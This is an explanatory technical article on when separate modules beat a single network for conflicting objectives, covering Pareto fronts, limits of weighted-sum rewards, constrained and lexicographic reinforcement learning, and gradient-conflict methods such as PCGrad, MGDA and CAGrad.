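# When separate modules for conflicting objectives beat one larger network

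## What is being compared, and what makes the comparison fair?

Many learning systems have to serve several objectives at once. An objective is any result a designer can score and wants more of. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* by Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) gives the example of a dam operator who wants electricity, water for irrigation and no floods. Past a certain point, improving one makes another worse.

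Engineers can build such a system in two broad ways. One is a monolithic model, a single neural network that uses the same parameters (its adjustable numbers, mostly connection weights) for all the objectives. The other is a set of modules, each a learned part with its own objective and parameters. A modular system also needs an arbiter, a rule or another learned part that turns the modules' outputs into one action or answer.

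Published comparisons have mixed results, partly because they compare different things. A modular system may win because of its architecture, because splitting up a network usually changes the training objective, or because the single network was not tuned properly.

### One conflict, built both ways

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built a small test case based on an animal's needs. An agent (a program that chooses actions) moves around a grid with four resources, two of which can be thought of as food and water. Each resource is concentrated in a different corner. The agent has an internal level for each resource, with a target of 5. Each level starts at 0.5, drops by 0.004 per step, and rises by the amount of its resource in the cell the agent moves to. An agent that stays in the food corner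 will run short of water.

Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by trial and error. After every action, the agent gets a reward, a number that scores only the step just taken. The reward is positive if the step brings the levels closer to their targets, so a long walk from the food to the water gets no reward until near the end. The value function accounts for later rewards by giving the total reward the agent can expect from a situation onward if it follows its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. A Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it first takes a particular action and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate Q-values only needs to take the action with the highest one.

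The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The value is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so γ sets how far ahead the agent plans. A ten-step delay reduces a reward to about a thousandth of its original size at γ = 0.5, the setting in the grid experiments, and to about nine tenths at γ = 0.99.

With several objectives, the reward and the value each become a list with one number per objective, so we can't always rank policies from worst to best. Suppose four policies keep food and water at average levels of (5, 2), (3, 3), (2, 5) and (2, 2). The last is worse than (3, 3) on both objectives. Among the other three, any policy that does better than another on one objective does worse on the other. These three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve unless another gets worse.

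To choose among them, someone has to decide how much each objective matters. The usual method is a weighted objective, also called linear scalarization, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.8 for food and 0.2 for water, (5, 2) has the highest score, 4.4. If the weights are reversed, (2, 5) scores highest, but no pair of weights gives the balanced policy (3, 3) the highest score.

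Dulberg and colleagues built a monolithic and a modular version of the agent. The monolithic version is a single network that takes in the nearby cells and all four resource levels, outputs a Q-value for each of the four possible moves, and learns from one reward that combines the four shortfalls. The modular version has four networks with the same inputs, each of which learns from the shortfall in one resource. An arbiter adds up the four networks' Q-values for each move and picks the move with the highest total.

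Developers who want a language-model assistant to be both helpful and harmless face the same choice. They can train one model on both objectives until it declines harmful requests itself, which is called built-in refusal. Or they can train the assistant mainly to help and add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens requests or answers and can block them. Both designs can cause over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests.

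### Where objectives can be kept apart

A system can keep its objectives separate at one stage and merge them at the next, and the easiest place to start separating them is the reward. Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, gives the example of a cleaning robot. If the robot learns from a single number, a collision and an empty battery both produce a low score, and the robot can't tell from the score which one happened. Three separate rewards, for avoiding collisions, cleaning and recharging, keep that information.

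Value estimates can stay separate even when there is only one policy. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) uses a value network whose early layers are shared by all objectives and whose last layer has a separate output for each. For each objective, the method calculates how much better an action turned out than predicted, turns that into a training signal, and limits how far the signal can push the policy. It applies the weights and adds the signals together only after this limiting step. The policy is a single network that takes the desired weights as an extra input. This is not a modular system by the definition above, because the objectives share one policy, but most of its training pipeline runs separately for each objective.

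A further step is to give each module its own policy. *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes designs in which each module ranks the available actions, and the arbiter takes a vote, adds up the values or follows the module with the highest value. Modules can also control different parts of the action, so that one steers left and right and another up and down. But if each module's results depend on what the other does, each has to adapt to the other's changes while both are learning, and their policies are not guaranteed to settle.

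Parameters can also be separated inside a single network. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers are replaced by many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. The experts have their own parameters but usually no objectives of their own, because the whole model is trained to predict the next token. Separate parameters also don't ensure separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that a network with fairly separate structure can have almost no separation of function. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise holds that separate architecture doesn't guarantee meaningful roles, so it makes the modules compete for inputs during training.

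The last place is the output. A guard model can work without sharing any parameters with the assistant, and a developer can attach it to a finished system. But if it can only pass or block answers, it cannot fix a bad one.

### A larger network can copy the modules

Strictly speaking, a single network can do anything that two specialized modules can do, if it is large enough.

A single network twice as wide as each of two modules can compute anything the pair can. Suppose modules A and B each have a layer that maps 500 units to 500 units. Each layer has 500 × 500 = 250,000 weights, so the pair has 500,000. One layer that maps 1,000 units to 1,000 has 1,000,000. If its first 500 units are assigned to A and the rest to B, half of its weights connect A's units to A's and B's to B's, and the other 500,000 are cross-connections between A and B. With the cross-connections set to zero, the large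 layer computes exactly what the two modules' layers compute side by side. Doing the same for every layer and putting the same arbiter on top reproduces the whole modular system. The best possible setting of the large network is therefore at least as good as the best possible setting of the modules, as long as both have the same objective and the same inputs.

The copying argument depends on the extra size. A square layer with 500,000 weights has about 707 units on each side, too few to hold two blocks of 500. In the grid experiments, both agents have about 1.09 million parameters. The single network has 1,024 hidden units per layer, and each of the four modules has 500. To hold all four side by side, the single network would need 2,000 units per layer and, if it has two hidden layers as the parameter counts suggest, roughly 4.1 million parameters. A narrower network may well represent the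 same behaviour differently, but the copying argument doesn't show that it can.

Training may not find a good setting of a network's weights even when one exists. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a convolutional network, an image classifier whose units each read a small patch and share their weights across patches. The researchers rewrote this network exactly as a much larger fully connected network with most weights at zero. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy. A fully connected network of the larger shape, trained from scratch, reached only about 55%, although it could represent the 72% solution. When the researchers trained the small network for about twenty passes through the data, copied it into the large one and then trained all the weights,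 the large network became more accurate than the small one. They also acknowledge that it is unclear which learning rate would make for a fair comparison between networks of such different size.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) compares two linear architectures that can represent exactly the same functions. They still reach different solutions when trained with gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

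### Where an advantage can come from

If a large enough single network can represent everything the modules can, the modules' advantage must come from something other than what they can represent. Easier learning is the most studied possibility. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analyses tasks that are sums of simpler parts, each of which depends on only a few dimensions of the input. In its simplified theory, which treats a network as linear in its parameters, the number of examples a single network needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. For modules with the same structure as the task, the number does not grow with that dimension. In experiments, modules with ordinary training did worse than the single network on the main test task but better on a nonlinear variant (a test error of 0.56 against 1.30). The modules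 did better on both only when a special procedure first matched each module to the right part of the input.

An apparent benefit of architecture can come from a change of objective. Van Seijen and colleagues distinguish the performance objective, which defines the behaviour the designer wants, from the learning objective, the feedback that actually changes the agent. Splitting a system into modules nearly always changes the learning objective. In Dulberg and colleagues' grid experiments, the single network's reward is the fall in one combined number, the square root of the summed fourth powers of the shortfalls. Each module's reward is the fall in the square of its own shortfall. If an agent with just two needs is 4 units short of water and 3 short of food, the single network's reward is 5.6 for one unit of water and 1.9 for one unit of food, a ratio of three to one. The modules' rewards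 are 7 and 5, so the single network has a much stronger incentive to deal with the worst shortage first. Both agents are then scored by the plain sum of shortfalls, which counts a unit of water and a unit of food equally, and in this example the modules' rewards are closer to that measure. To isolate the effect of architecture, an experiment would also train a single network on the sum of the modules' rewards.

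Modules may also receive less input than the single network. Van Seijen and colleagues imagine a robot that must collect n pieces of fruit on a ten-by-ten grid as fast as possible. The robot and each fruit can be in any of 100 places, which makes 10²ⁿ⁺² situations. A module for one fruit can ignore the rest, so it faces only 10⁴. With five fruits, that is a trillion situations for the single network and ten thousand for each of the five modules. Part of this reduction comes from giving up the original goal, since finding the shortest route through all the fruit is a travelling salesman problem and no module tries to solve it. An arbiter that always heads for the nearest fruit finds decent routes, but not necessarily the best one. In the food-and-water grid, every module received the full input, so narrower input cannot explain any difference there.

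Separate modules also make behaviour easier to adjust after training. The owner of Tajmajer's cleaning robot can make it more careful and less thorough, or switch one behaviour off, by changing a multiplier and leaving the networks as they are. Hayes and colleagues add that separate values help explain decisions. If a robot smashed a vase when it could have swerved, a single value function can show only that swerving would have lowered the total by, say, 3.451. Separate values could show that swerving would have saved the vase and raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percent. These are good reasons to keep objectives separate even if performance is equal. But explanation needs only separate value estimates, which one network with several outputs can supply.

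### Which resources to match

A matched comparison gives both designs the same budget of some stated resource. Six budgets matter for the comparisons here.

| Resource | What it counts | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | All the weights in storage | Extra capacity looks like a benefit of separation |
| Active parameters | The weights that process one token or input | One design does far more work per token |
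| Data | Examples, or steps in the environment | Modules that each collect their own experience get several times as much |
| Training computation | Arithmetic over the whole of training | The winner may only have trained for longer |
| Inference computation | Arithmetic for each answer or action | A guard model adds a second model to every request |
| Tuning effort | Settings tried for each design | The neglected design loses |

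Matching all six is often impossible. For example, a mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, while an ordinary "dense" network uses all of them, so the two can have equal total parameters or equal active parameters, but not both.

Whether the networks are matched on computation or on total parameters can decide the result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small language models and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their main mixture-of-experts variants scored between 33.93 and 34.72. A dense network with the same computation per token scored 34.49, effectively a tie. A dense network with the same total parameters did much better, scoring 29.36, but used about 93 times as much computation per token in the layers concerned. Both comparisons are accurate, but Ternovtsii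 and Bilak point out that the dense network in the first was so narrow that nobody would deploy it.

The amount of training data can also reverse the result. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) matched active parameters across more than 2,000 training runs. In its smallest models, with 10 and 20 million active parameters, mixtures of experts consistently failed to beat dense networks. When the 10-million models were trained on 20 times as much data, and the 20-million models on 5 times as much, they behaved like the larger models, in which even badly configured mixtures often beat dense networks. Another experiment in the paper came close to isolating the effect of the architecture. It split a dense layer into two, four or eight smaller parts that were all active on every token, which left total and active parameters unchanged but made performance worse at every scale.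 In these models, the gain came from the parameters that sparse routing adds without increasing the number active on each token, and division by itself reduced performance.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest matching. It held total parameters and training computation equal and also searched for good shapes for the dense networks. At two billion parameters, the mixtures beat the dense networks only when between about 15% and 48% of their parameters were active. At the best setting, 20%, they needed 4.6 times as much text, because they use less computation per token and so process more tokens with the same total. Repeating a smaller body of text removed most of the need for extra text. In larger models, the mixtures trained this way kept their lead in predicting text, though their scores on tests of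 knowledge fell.

All of this applies beyond language models. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) argues that no single measure of efficiency is enough, and gives examples in which the ranking of two models reverses when the measure changes.

Equal tuning is the hardest condition to check, because papers seldom report how many settings the researchers tried for each design. The grid experiments were reasonably fair in this respect. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that worked best for the single network and used it for the modules too, which if anything favours the single network.

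### Conflict and mere difference

Objectives conflict when the best outcome for one rules out the best outcome for another, however large the network. Tasks can be very different without conflicting, as with translating French and adding numbers, which a sufficiently large network can do well together. Food and water conflict in the grid because they lie in different corners and the agent can be in only one place at a time. If they were in the same cell, most of the conflict would disappear, though the two needs would be just as different.

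Training can run into trouble whether or not the objectives themselves conflict. Gradient conflict means that two objectives call for parameter updates in opposing directions (their inner product is negative). Interference, also called negative transfer, is the loss in performance on one objective caused by training the same parameters on another. Both can arise between compatible tasks simply because the network is small or at an awkward stage of training, and more capacity or better training may then fix the problem. But if two objectives require the agent to be in different corners at the same time, neither remedy can satisfy both, and a modular agent with a perfect arbiter would face the same Pareto front.

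Separation can also hurt performance when tasks differ but do not conflict. In *CURIOUS* (2018), which trains a simulated robot arm on several kinds of goal, one shared policy outperformed a set of separate experts. The suggested reason is that a shared policy can reuse parts of its network for similar goals. However, shared policies of this kind are more prone to forgetting what they have learned.

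## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum not reach?

In the food-and-water example, no pair of weights picked the balanced policy (3, 3). That follows from the geometry of weighted sums, so a larger network would not change it.

### Why the middle policy never wins

Suppose an agent with two objectives can follow one of three policies. Their returns, or total rewards over one full run of the task, are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, they score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). If w is at least one half, the first policy scores 5 or more. If w is smaller, the third policy scores more than 5. The middle policy always scores 4, so no choice of w makes it the best.

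On a graph of the two returns, all outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. Maximising the score moves this line as far outwards as it can go while still touching an attainable outcome. There, it can touch only the outer edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every outcome. The point (4, 4) is in a dent, behind the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the same explanation for why fixed reward weights miss some trade-offs in language model training.

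People sometimes want a policy that a weighted sum cannot reach. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two kinds of client, even if no set of prices makes it the most profitable.

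Designing the reward more cleverly doesn't get around the problem. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single-number reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective rule only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes ranking policies by their worst objective, for example. A designer who already knows which fixed, non-random policy is best can still always write a reward that makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

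### What a coin flip can fix

The agent could flip a coin before each episode, following the first policy on heads and the third on tails. Its average return would be (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of policies on the convex hull cover the whole Pareto front whenever the agent may choose between policies at random and only average returns matter.

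Alternating between actions can replace the coin flip, and it can balance the objectives even within a single episode. In an example the survey adapts from earlier work by White, an agent chooses at every step between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing (1, 1) gives a total of (10, 10), while alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2).

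The limit therefore matters when each episode has to be balanced and the agent can't switch partway through. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways to score a policy. If R is the list of returns from one episode and u is a function that scores that list, the designer can maximise u(E[R]), the score of the average, or E[u(R)], the average of the scores. Let u be the smaller of the two returns. The coin flip gets 5 on the first measure and 0 on the second, because one objective gets nothing in every episode. The middle policy gets 4 on both. The first measure suits a commuter whose employer lets early days make up for late ones, and the second suits a commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival. When u is a weighted sum, the two measures are always equal, so no choice of weights can express the second commuter's problem.

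Even where a mixture would be fine, training on a weighted objective does not favor the right one. Both extremes and every mixture of them score 5 at equal weights, and one extreme scores highest at any other weights.

### Constraints

Many requirements are minimums or maximums. A designer might want as much as possible of the first objective, provided that the second averages at least 4. The general problem is to maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for each constraint i, where Vᵢ(π) is the average reward that policy π earns on objective i and cᵢ is the required minimum.

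The usual method gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, λᵢ, which acts as a weight that adjusts itself. The policy maximises

V₀(π) + Σ λᵢ(Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ),

while the training algorithm raises λᵢ whenever the agent falls short of cᵢ and lowers it, but never below zero, whenever the agent has some to spare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard setup as one policy network with two value estimates, one for reward and one for safety cost. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies the same formula to language models, with fixed weights for the soft objectives and multipliers for the hard ones, and Safe RLHF, which a later section covers, also uses a multiplier. None of this requires a separate policy for each objective.

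But at any moment, the Lagrangian is still a weighted sum. In the three-policy example, (10, 0) scores highest when λ is below 1, and (0, 10) scores highest when it is above 1. The multiplier moves back and forth around 1, so the agent keeps switching between the two extremes. If it spends 60% of its episodes on the first and 40% on the second, it averages (6, 4), the best average that meets the constraint. Neither policy is good by itself, so it would be a mistake to stop training and keep the latest one.

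Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found this failure in a simple task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region between them. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each step solves the task. But for every setting of the multipliers except one, the policy that maximizes the weighted sum ignores at least one requirement, and at that one setting all policies tie.

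Their remedy is to train one policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, and keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use. Each multiplier then tracks how far behind the agent is on one requirement. They prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, the agent meets every constraint in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward. In a larger test, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, and all 100 runs met all four requirements.

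*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to smooth out the switching by replacing the multiplier's abrupt jump at the constraint boundary with a continuous response. It reports competitive rewards with closer tracking of the constraints.

These guarantees concern averages, but some limits have to hold in every episode. The method in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also needs only one agent. It adds the cost accumulated so far to the agent's input and penalises every episode that goes over the limit. With an infinite penalty, the best policy never exceeds the limit, as long as some policy can stay within it.

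### Strict priorities

Sometimes one objective should come first, no matter how much worse the policy does on the others. Policy π then beats π′ if V₁(π) > V₁(π′), or if V₁(π) = V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′). This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) define the "safety first" preference, under which a gamble with any chance of disaster is worse than every safe alternative. They show that no single-number utility can express this preference. If an accident costs 1,000 points, an agent will accept a one-in-2,000 chance of an accident to gain one point. A higher penalty lowers the risk the agent will accept, but not to zero. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty makes the right policy optimal, but the designer usually doesn't know how large it has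 to be.

Prioritized soft Q-decomposition enforces priorities with separate modules. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, first train a module on the top objective alone. In each state s, this module allows an action a only if

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ ε₁,

where the maximum is over all actions a′. In other words, the action must be within a tolerance ε₁ of the best one. The next module learns to do as well as it can using only the allowed actions, and so on down the list. With n objectives, the arbiter adds up

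ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln cₙ₋₁(s, a) + Qₙ(s, a),

where cᵢ is 1 if module i allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 is minus infinity, a single veto rules an action out, however much the last module values it. The "soft" in the name means that the agent picks among the remaining actions at random, favouring those with higher values.

This does not seem to be a counterexample to Skalse and Abate, even though Rietz and colleagues describe their sum as a single reward for the whole task. Their reward can be minus infinity, it allows a tolerance, and a designer can only write it down after training the higher-priority modules.

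In the first experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. An agent that combined two separately trained modules never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck inside the U, because the second module had learned to head straight for the goal without the first blocking its way. Rietz and colleagues then retrained the second module under the first module's restrictions, using only saved data, and the agent learned to drive out and around. Unlike the five comparison methods, it also had no collisions while learning. Some of those methods reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle. On a simulated robot arm, the method avoided a forbidden area, while an agent that added the two modules' values moved through it. The main weakness is that someone has to set each tolerance by hand, on the scale of the learned Q-values.

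One network can also learn strict priorities, so they don't require modules. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single policy network and calculates a separate parameter update for each objective. It then changes the lowest-priority update just enough that, to a first approximation, it doesn't worsen any higher-priority objective. In the paper's navigation tests, this method did better than two earlier methods for strict priorities. The paper criticises prioritized soft Q-decomposition but doesn't include it in those tests, so the results don't settle which design is better. The practical advantage of modules is that a developer can reuse one trained obstacle-avoidance module with many different goals.

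### Levels to hold

Some quantities should be neither too low nor too high, like the water level in a lake that people use for both irrigation and boating. A weighted sum of raw amounts can't express this, because more always counts as better. A penalty for distance from the target can:

−Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − hᵢ*)²,

where hᵢ is the current level and hᵢ* the target, or set point. This is still a weighted sum, but of different quantities. One network can learn from it as long as it can observe the levels, and the single-network version of the food-and-water agent learns from a reward of this general kind.

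Targets for totals are harder to handle. Roijers and colleagues discuss the Tchebycheff function, which scores a policy by its largest weighted distance from a reference point p. Apart from a small extra term, the score is −max wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ|. With p at (10, 10) and equal weights of 0.5, the three policies score −5, −3 and −5, so the middle one wins. But the agent can't score each step separately and add up the results. If the target is (3, 3), a step worth (0, 3) followed by one worth (3, 0) hits it exactly, though each step alone falls 3 short on one objective.

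The agent may therefore need to remember what it has already earned. Suppose it wants the smaller of its two totals to be as large as possible, and its last choice is between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has (3, 3) so far, it should take (4, 4). If it has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5). A single network can do this without modules if its input includes the running totals.

### Weights that change after training

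A weighted sum can be the right objective even when nobody knows the weights in advance. If the mine owner cares only about income, the weights are the mineral prices, which change daily, and retraining every morning would be wasteful. The owner could instead store a policy for each useful corner of the convex hull and pick the best one each day, or train a single policy π(a | s, w) that takes the weights w as an input, as Ambadkar and colleagues do. During training, the algorithm draws many weights and maximises the average of w · V(π(· | ·, w)), where V is the list of returns.

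A weight-conditioned policy removes the need to retrain, but if it still maximises a weighted sum, it misses the same trade-offs. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) tried 100 weight settings on a tiny task with four states and two actions. Weighted sums found only the corners of the Pareto front, while a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff function also reached points in between. They also prove that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, each setting of the weights in the smoothed function leads to exactly one outcome, which changes gradually as the weights change.

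They also compared six methods on eight larger tasks, ranking them by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a method's policies match or beat. Their full method had an average rank of 1.75, against 4.25 for the weighted sum. A simpler version averaged 3.00. It used the new objective but left out a term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. The weighted-sum method and both new ones shared a codebase and had the same amount of training experience, so much of the gain probably comes from the objective. On a measure of average usefulness to users with different preferences, the gap was smaller (3.12 against 3.88) and within the margin of error.

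### An arbiter that adds keeps the fault

All of these are faults of the objective, and a developer can often fix them by training one network differently. Splitting the network into modules doesn't fix them if the arbiter adds up the modules' values with fixed weights. Suppose each module correctly estimates its own objective's return under the policy that the whole system follows. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

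Σ wᵢQᵢ(s, a) = Q_w(s, a),

where Q_w is the Q-value that a monolithic model would learn from the weighted reward. The arbiter then ranks actions exactly as that model does. Faced with (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), it never chooses the middle option either. Rietz and colleagues add that a low-priority module with large enough rewards can still override a high-priority one.

An arbiter that uses vetoes, or bases its choice on the worst-off objective, can reach trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot. So can a single network that has a separate value output for each objective and uses the same rule. The fair comparison for a modular system with a veto is therefore a single network trained with the same constraint or priority. Not every nonlinear rule helps, though. Hayes and colleagues object to treating objectives as separate agents that vote or bargain, because nothing guarantees that the user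 wants the resulting compromise.

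## What does gradient conflict do to a shared network, and can it be repaired?

Even when a weighted sum is the right objective, a single network can do badly on it. All the objectives train the same parameters, so an update that helps one can undo progress on another. Several methods try to fix this by changing the updates without splitting the network. If they work, gradient conflict would no longer be a reason to use separate modules.

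### When opposing gradients do harm

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an objective. The gradient of a loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. If a training step changes the parameters by −αd, where d is the update direction and α is a small step size, the loss on objective i falls by about α(gᵢ · d), where gᵢ is that objective's gradient. The inner product gᵢ · d (the sum of the products of matching entries) therefore measures immediate progress on objective i. Two gradients conflict when g₁ · g₂ is negative, and a small step that uses either one as d then raises the other objective's loss.

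Conflicting gradients need not be a problem. As Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, following the sum of the gradients still lowers the summed loss if the steps are small enough. They attribute the harm to three conditions occurring together, which they call the tragic triad: the gradients oppose each other, one is much longer than the other, and the loss has high curvature, meaning that the gradient changes quickly along the step. The longer gradient then dominates the update. Because of the curvature, the step lowers the dominant objective's loss less than expected from the gradients, and raises the other objective's loss more.

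*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows this on a problem with only two parameters. Ordinary gradient descent got stuck from two of five starting points, jumping between the walls of a steep valley and hardly moving along the floor. Yu and colleagues also looked for the triad in a real network learning two simulated robot-arm tasks. Over the first 100 updates, the curvature stayed positive and kept rising. When the gradients conflicted, they were usually opposed and unequal enough to meet the first two conditions, until the network began to learn the second task.

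### How gradient surgery changes an update

The gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1) conflict because their inner product is −1. Their sum is (0, 1), which makes progress of 1 on the second objective and none on the first.

Yu and colleagues call their repair PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂,

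and the same for g₂ with the roles reversed. Here |g₂|² is 2, so g₁′ = (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to g₂ and no longer hurts the second objective. Likewise, |g₁|² is 1, so g₂′ = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1). The new update is the sum, (0.5, 1.5). It makes progress of 0.5 on the first objective and 1 on the second. When two gradients don't conflict, PCGrad leaves them alone. With more than two objectives, it compares each gradient with all the others in random order.

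PCGrad fails when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 0), PCGrad projects both to zero and training stops, although following their sum, (−1, 0), would still lower the total loss. For two convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad either finds the minimum of the sum or stops at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They argue that this is unlikely in practice because each update uses a small random batch of data.

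They also give conditions under which one PCGrad step is guaranteed to reach a total loss at least as low as an ordinary step does. The curvature and the step size must be large enough, and the cosine of the angle between the gradients must be no greater than −Φ, where

Φ = 2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²).

Φ is 1 when the gradients are equally long and approaches 0 as they become more unequal. In the example above, the cosine is −0.71 and Φ is 0.94, so the guarantee does not apply. It could apply if g₂ were three times as long, since Φ would drop to 0.45.

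The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, looks for a direction that improves every objective. Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted it to large networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. At each step it finds the shortest mixture of the gradients:

minimise |Σ αᵢgᵢ|², with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1.

With two objectives, α₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|², limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, α₁ is 3/5, so the update is (0.2, 0.4), with progress of 0.2 on both objectives. If the shortest mixture has length zero, no direction improves every objective at once, and MGDA stops.

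Both PCGrad and MGDA can end up almost anywhere on the Pareto front, so the starting parameters may decide which trade-off the user gets. Liu and colleagues designed conflict-averse gradient descent, or CAGrad, to avoid this. It starts from the average gradient g₀ and searches nearby for the update that does most for the worst-off objective:

maximise minᵢ (gᵢ · d), subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|.

The constant c sets how far the update may stray. At c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows very large it approaches MGDA. CAGrad can find d without searching over every parameter, by solving an equivalent problem with only one unknown per objective. Liu and colleagues prove that, for c below 1, CAGrad settles at a stationary point of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero. Ordinary training with equal weights also moves toward such a point, so CAGrad changes only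 the path that training takes, not the objective.

| Method | Update | Progress on objective 1 | Progress on objective 2 | Share of weight on g₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 57% |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60% |

Every update in the table is a weighted sum of the same two gradients. PCGrad's, for instance, is 2g₁ + 1.5g₂. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the losses at each step. Unlike an ordinary weighted objective, PCGrad can change the weights during training, so it is worth using only if it beats a good set of fixed weights.

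### Large gains over weak baselines

In early experiments, Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. One network trained with PCGrad solved all the tasks in a set of ten and about 70% of those in a set of fifty. With ordinary training, the same kind of network solved fewer than half the tasks in each set. Separate networks, one per task, eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples of experience on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger.

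Kurin and colleagues suspected that the ordinary network had not been tested fairly. They compared five specialised methods, including PCGrad and MGDA, with a baseline that minimised an unweighted sum of the losses. The tests covered overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces (the CelebA dataset), street scenes, and Meta-World. All methods had access to the same standard regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training examples too closely. On Meta-World, the researchers also stored more past experience and changed the reward normalisation, which puts rewards on a common scale. None of the specialised methods consistently beat the plain sum. PCGrad's average on Meta-World's fifty tasks was slightly higher, but not significantly. Kurin and colleagues think the original baseline did badly because it lacked reward normalisation.

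The plain sum also took much less computation, because it needs one gradient calculation per update, while PCGrad needs one per objective. PCGrad was about 35 times slower on the 40 face attributes, but only 30% slower on street scenes. On the fifty robot tasks, a plain run took about 15 hours and a PCGrad run took more than a week, long enough for a developer to try at least eleven settings of the plain sum.

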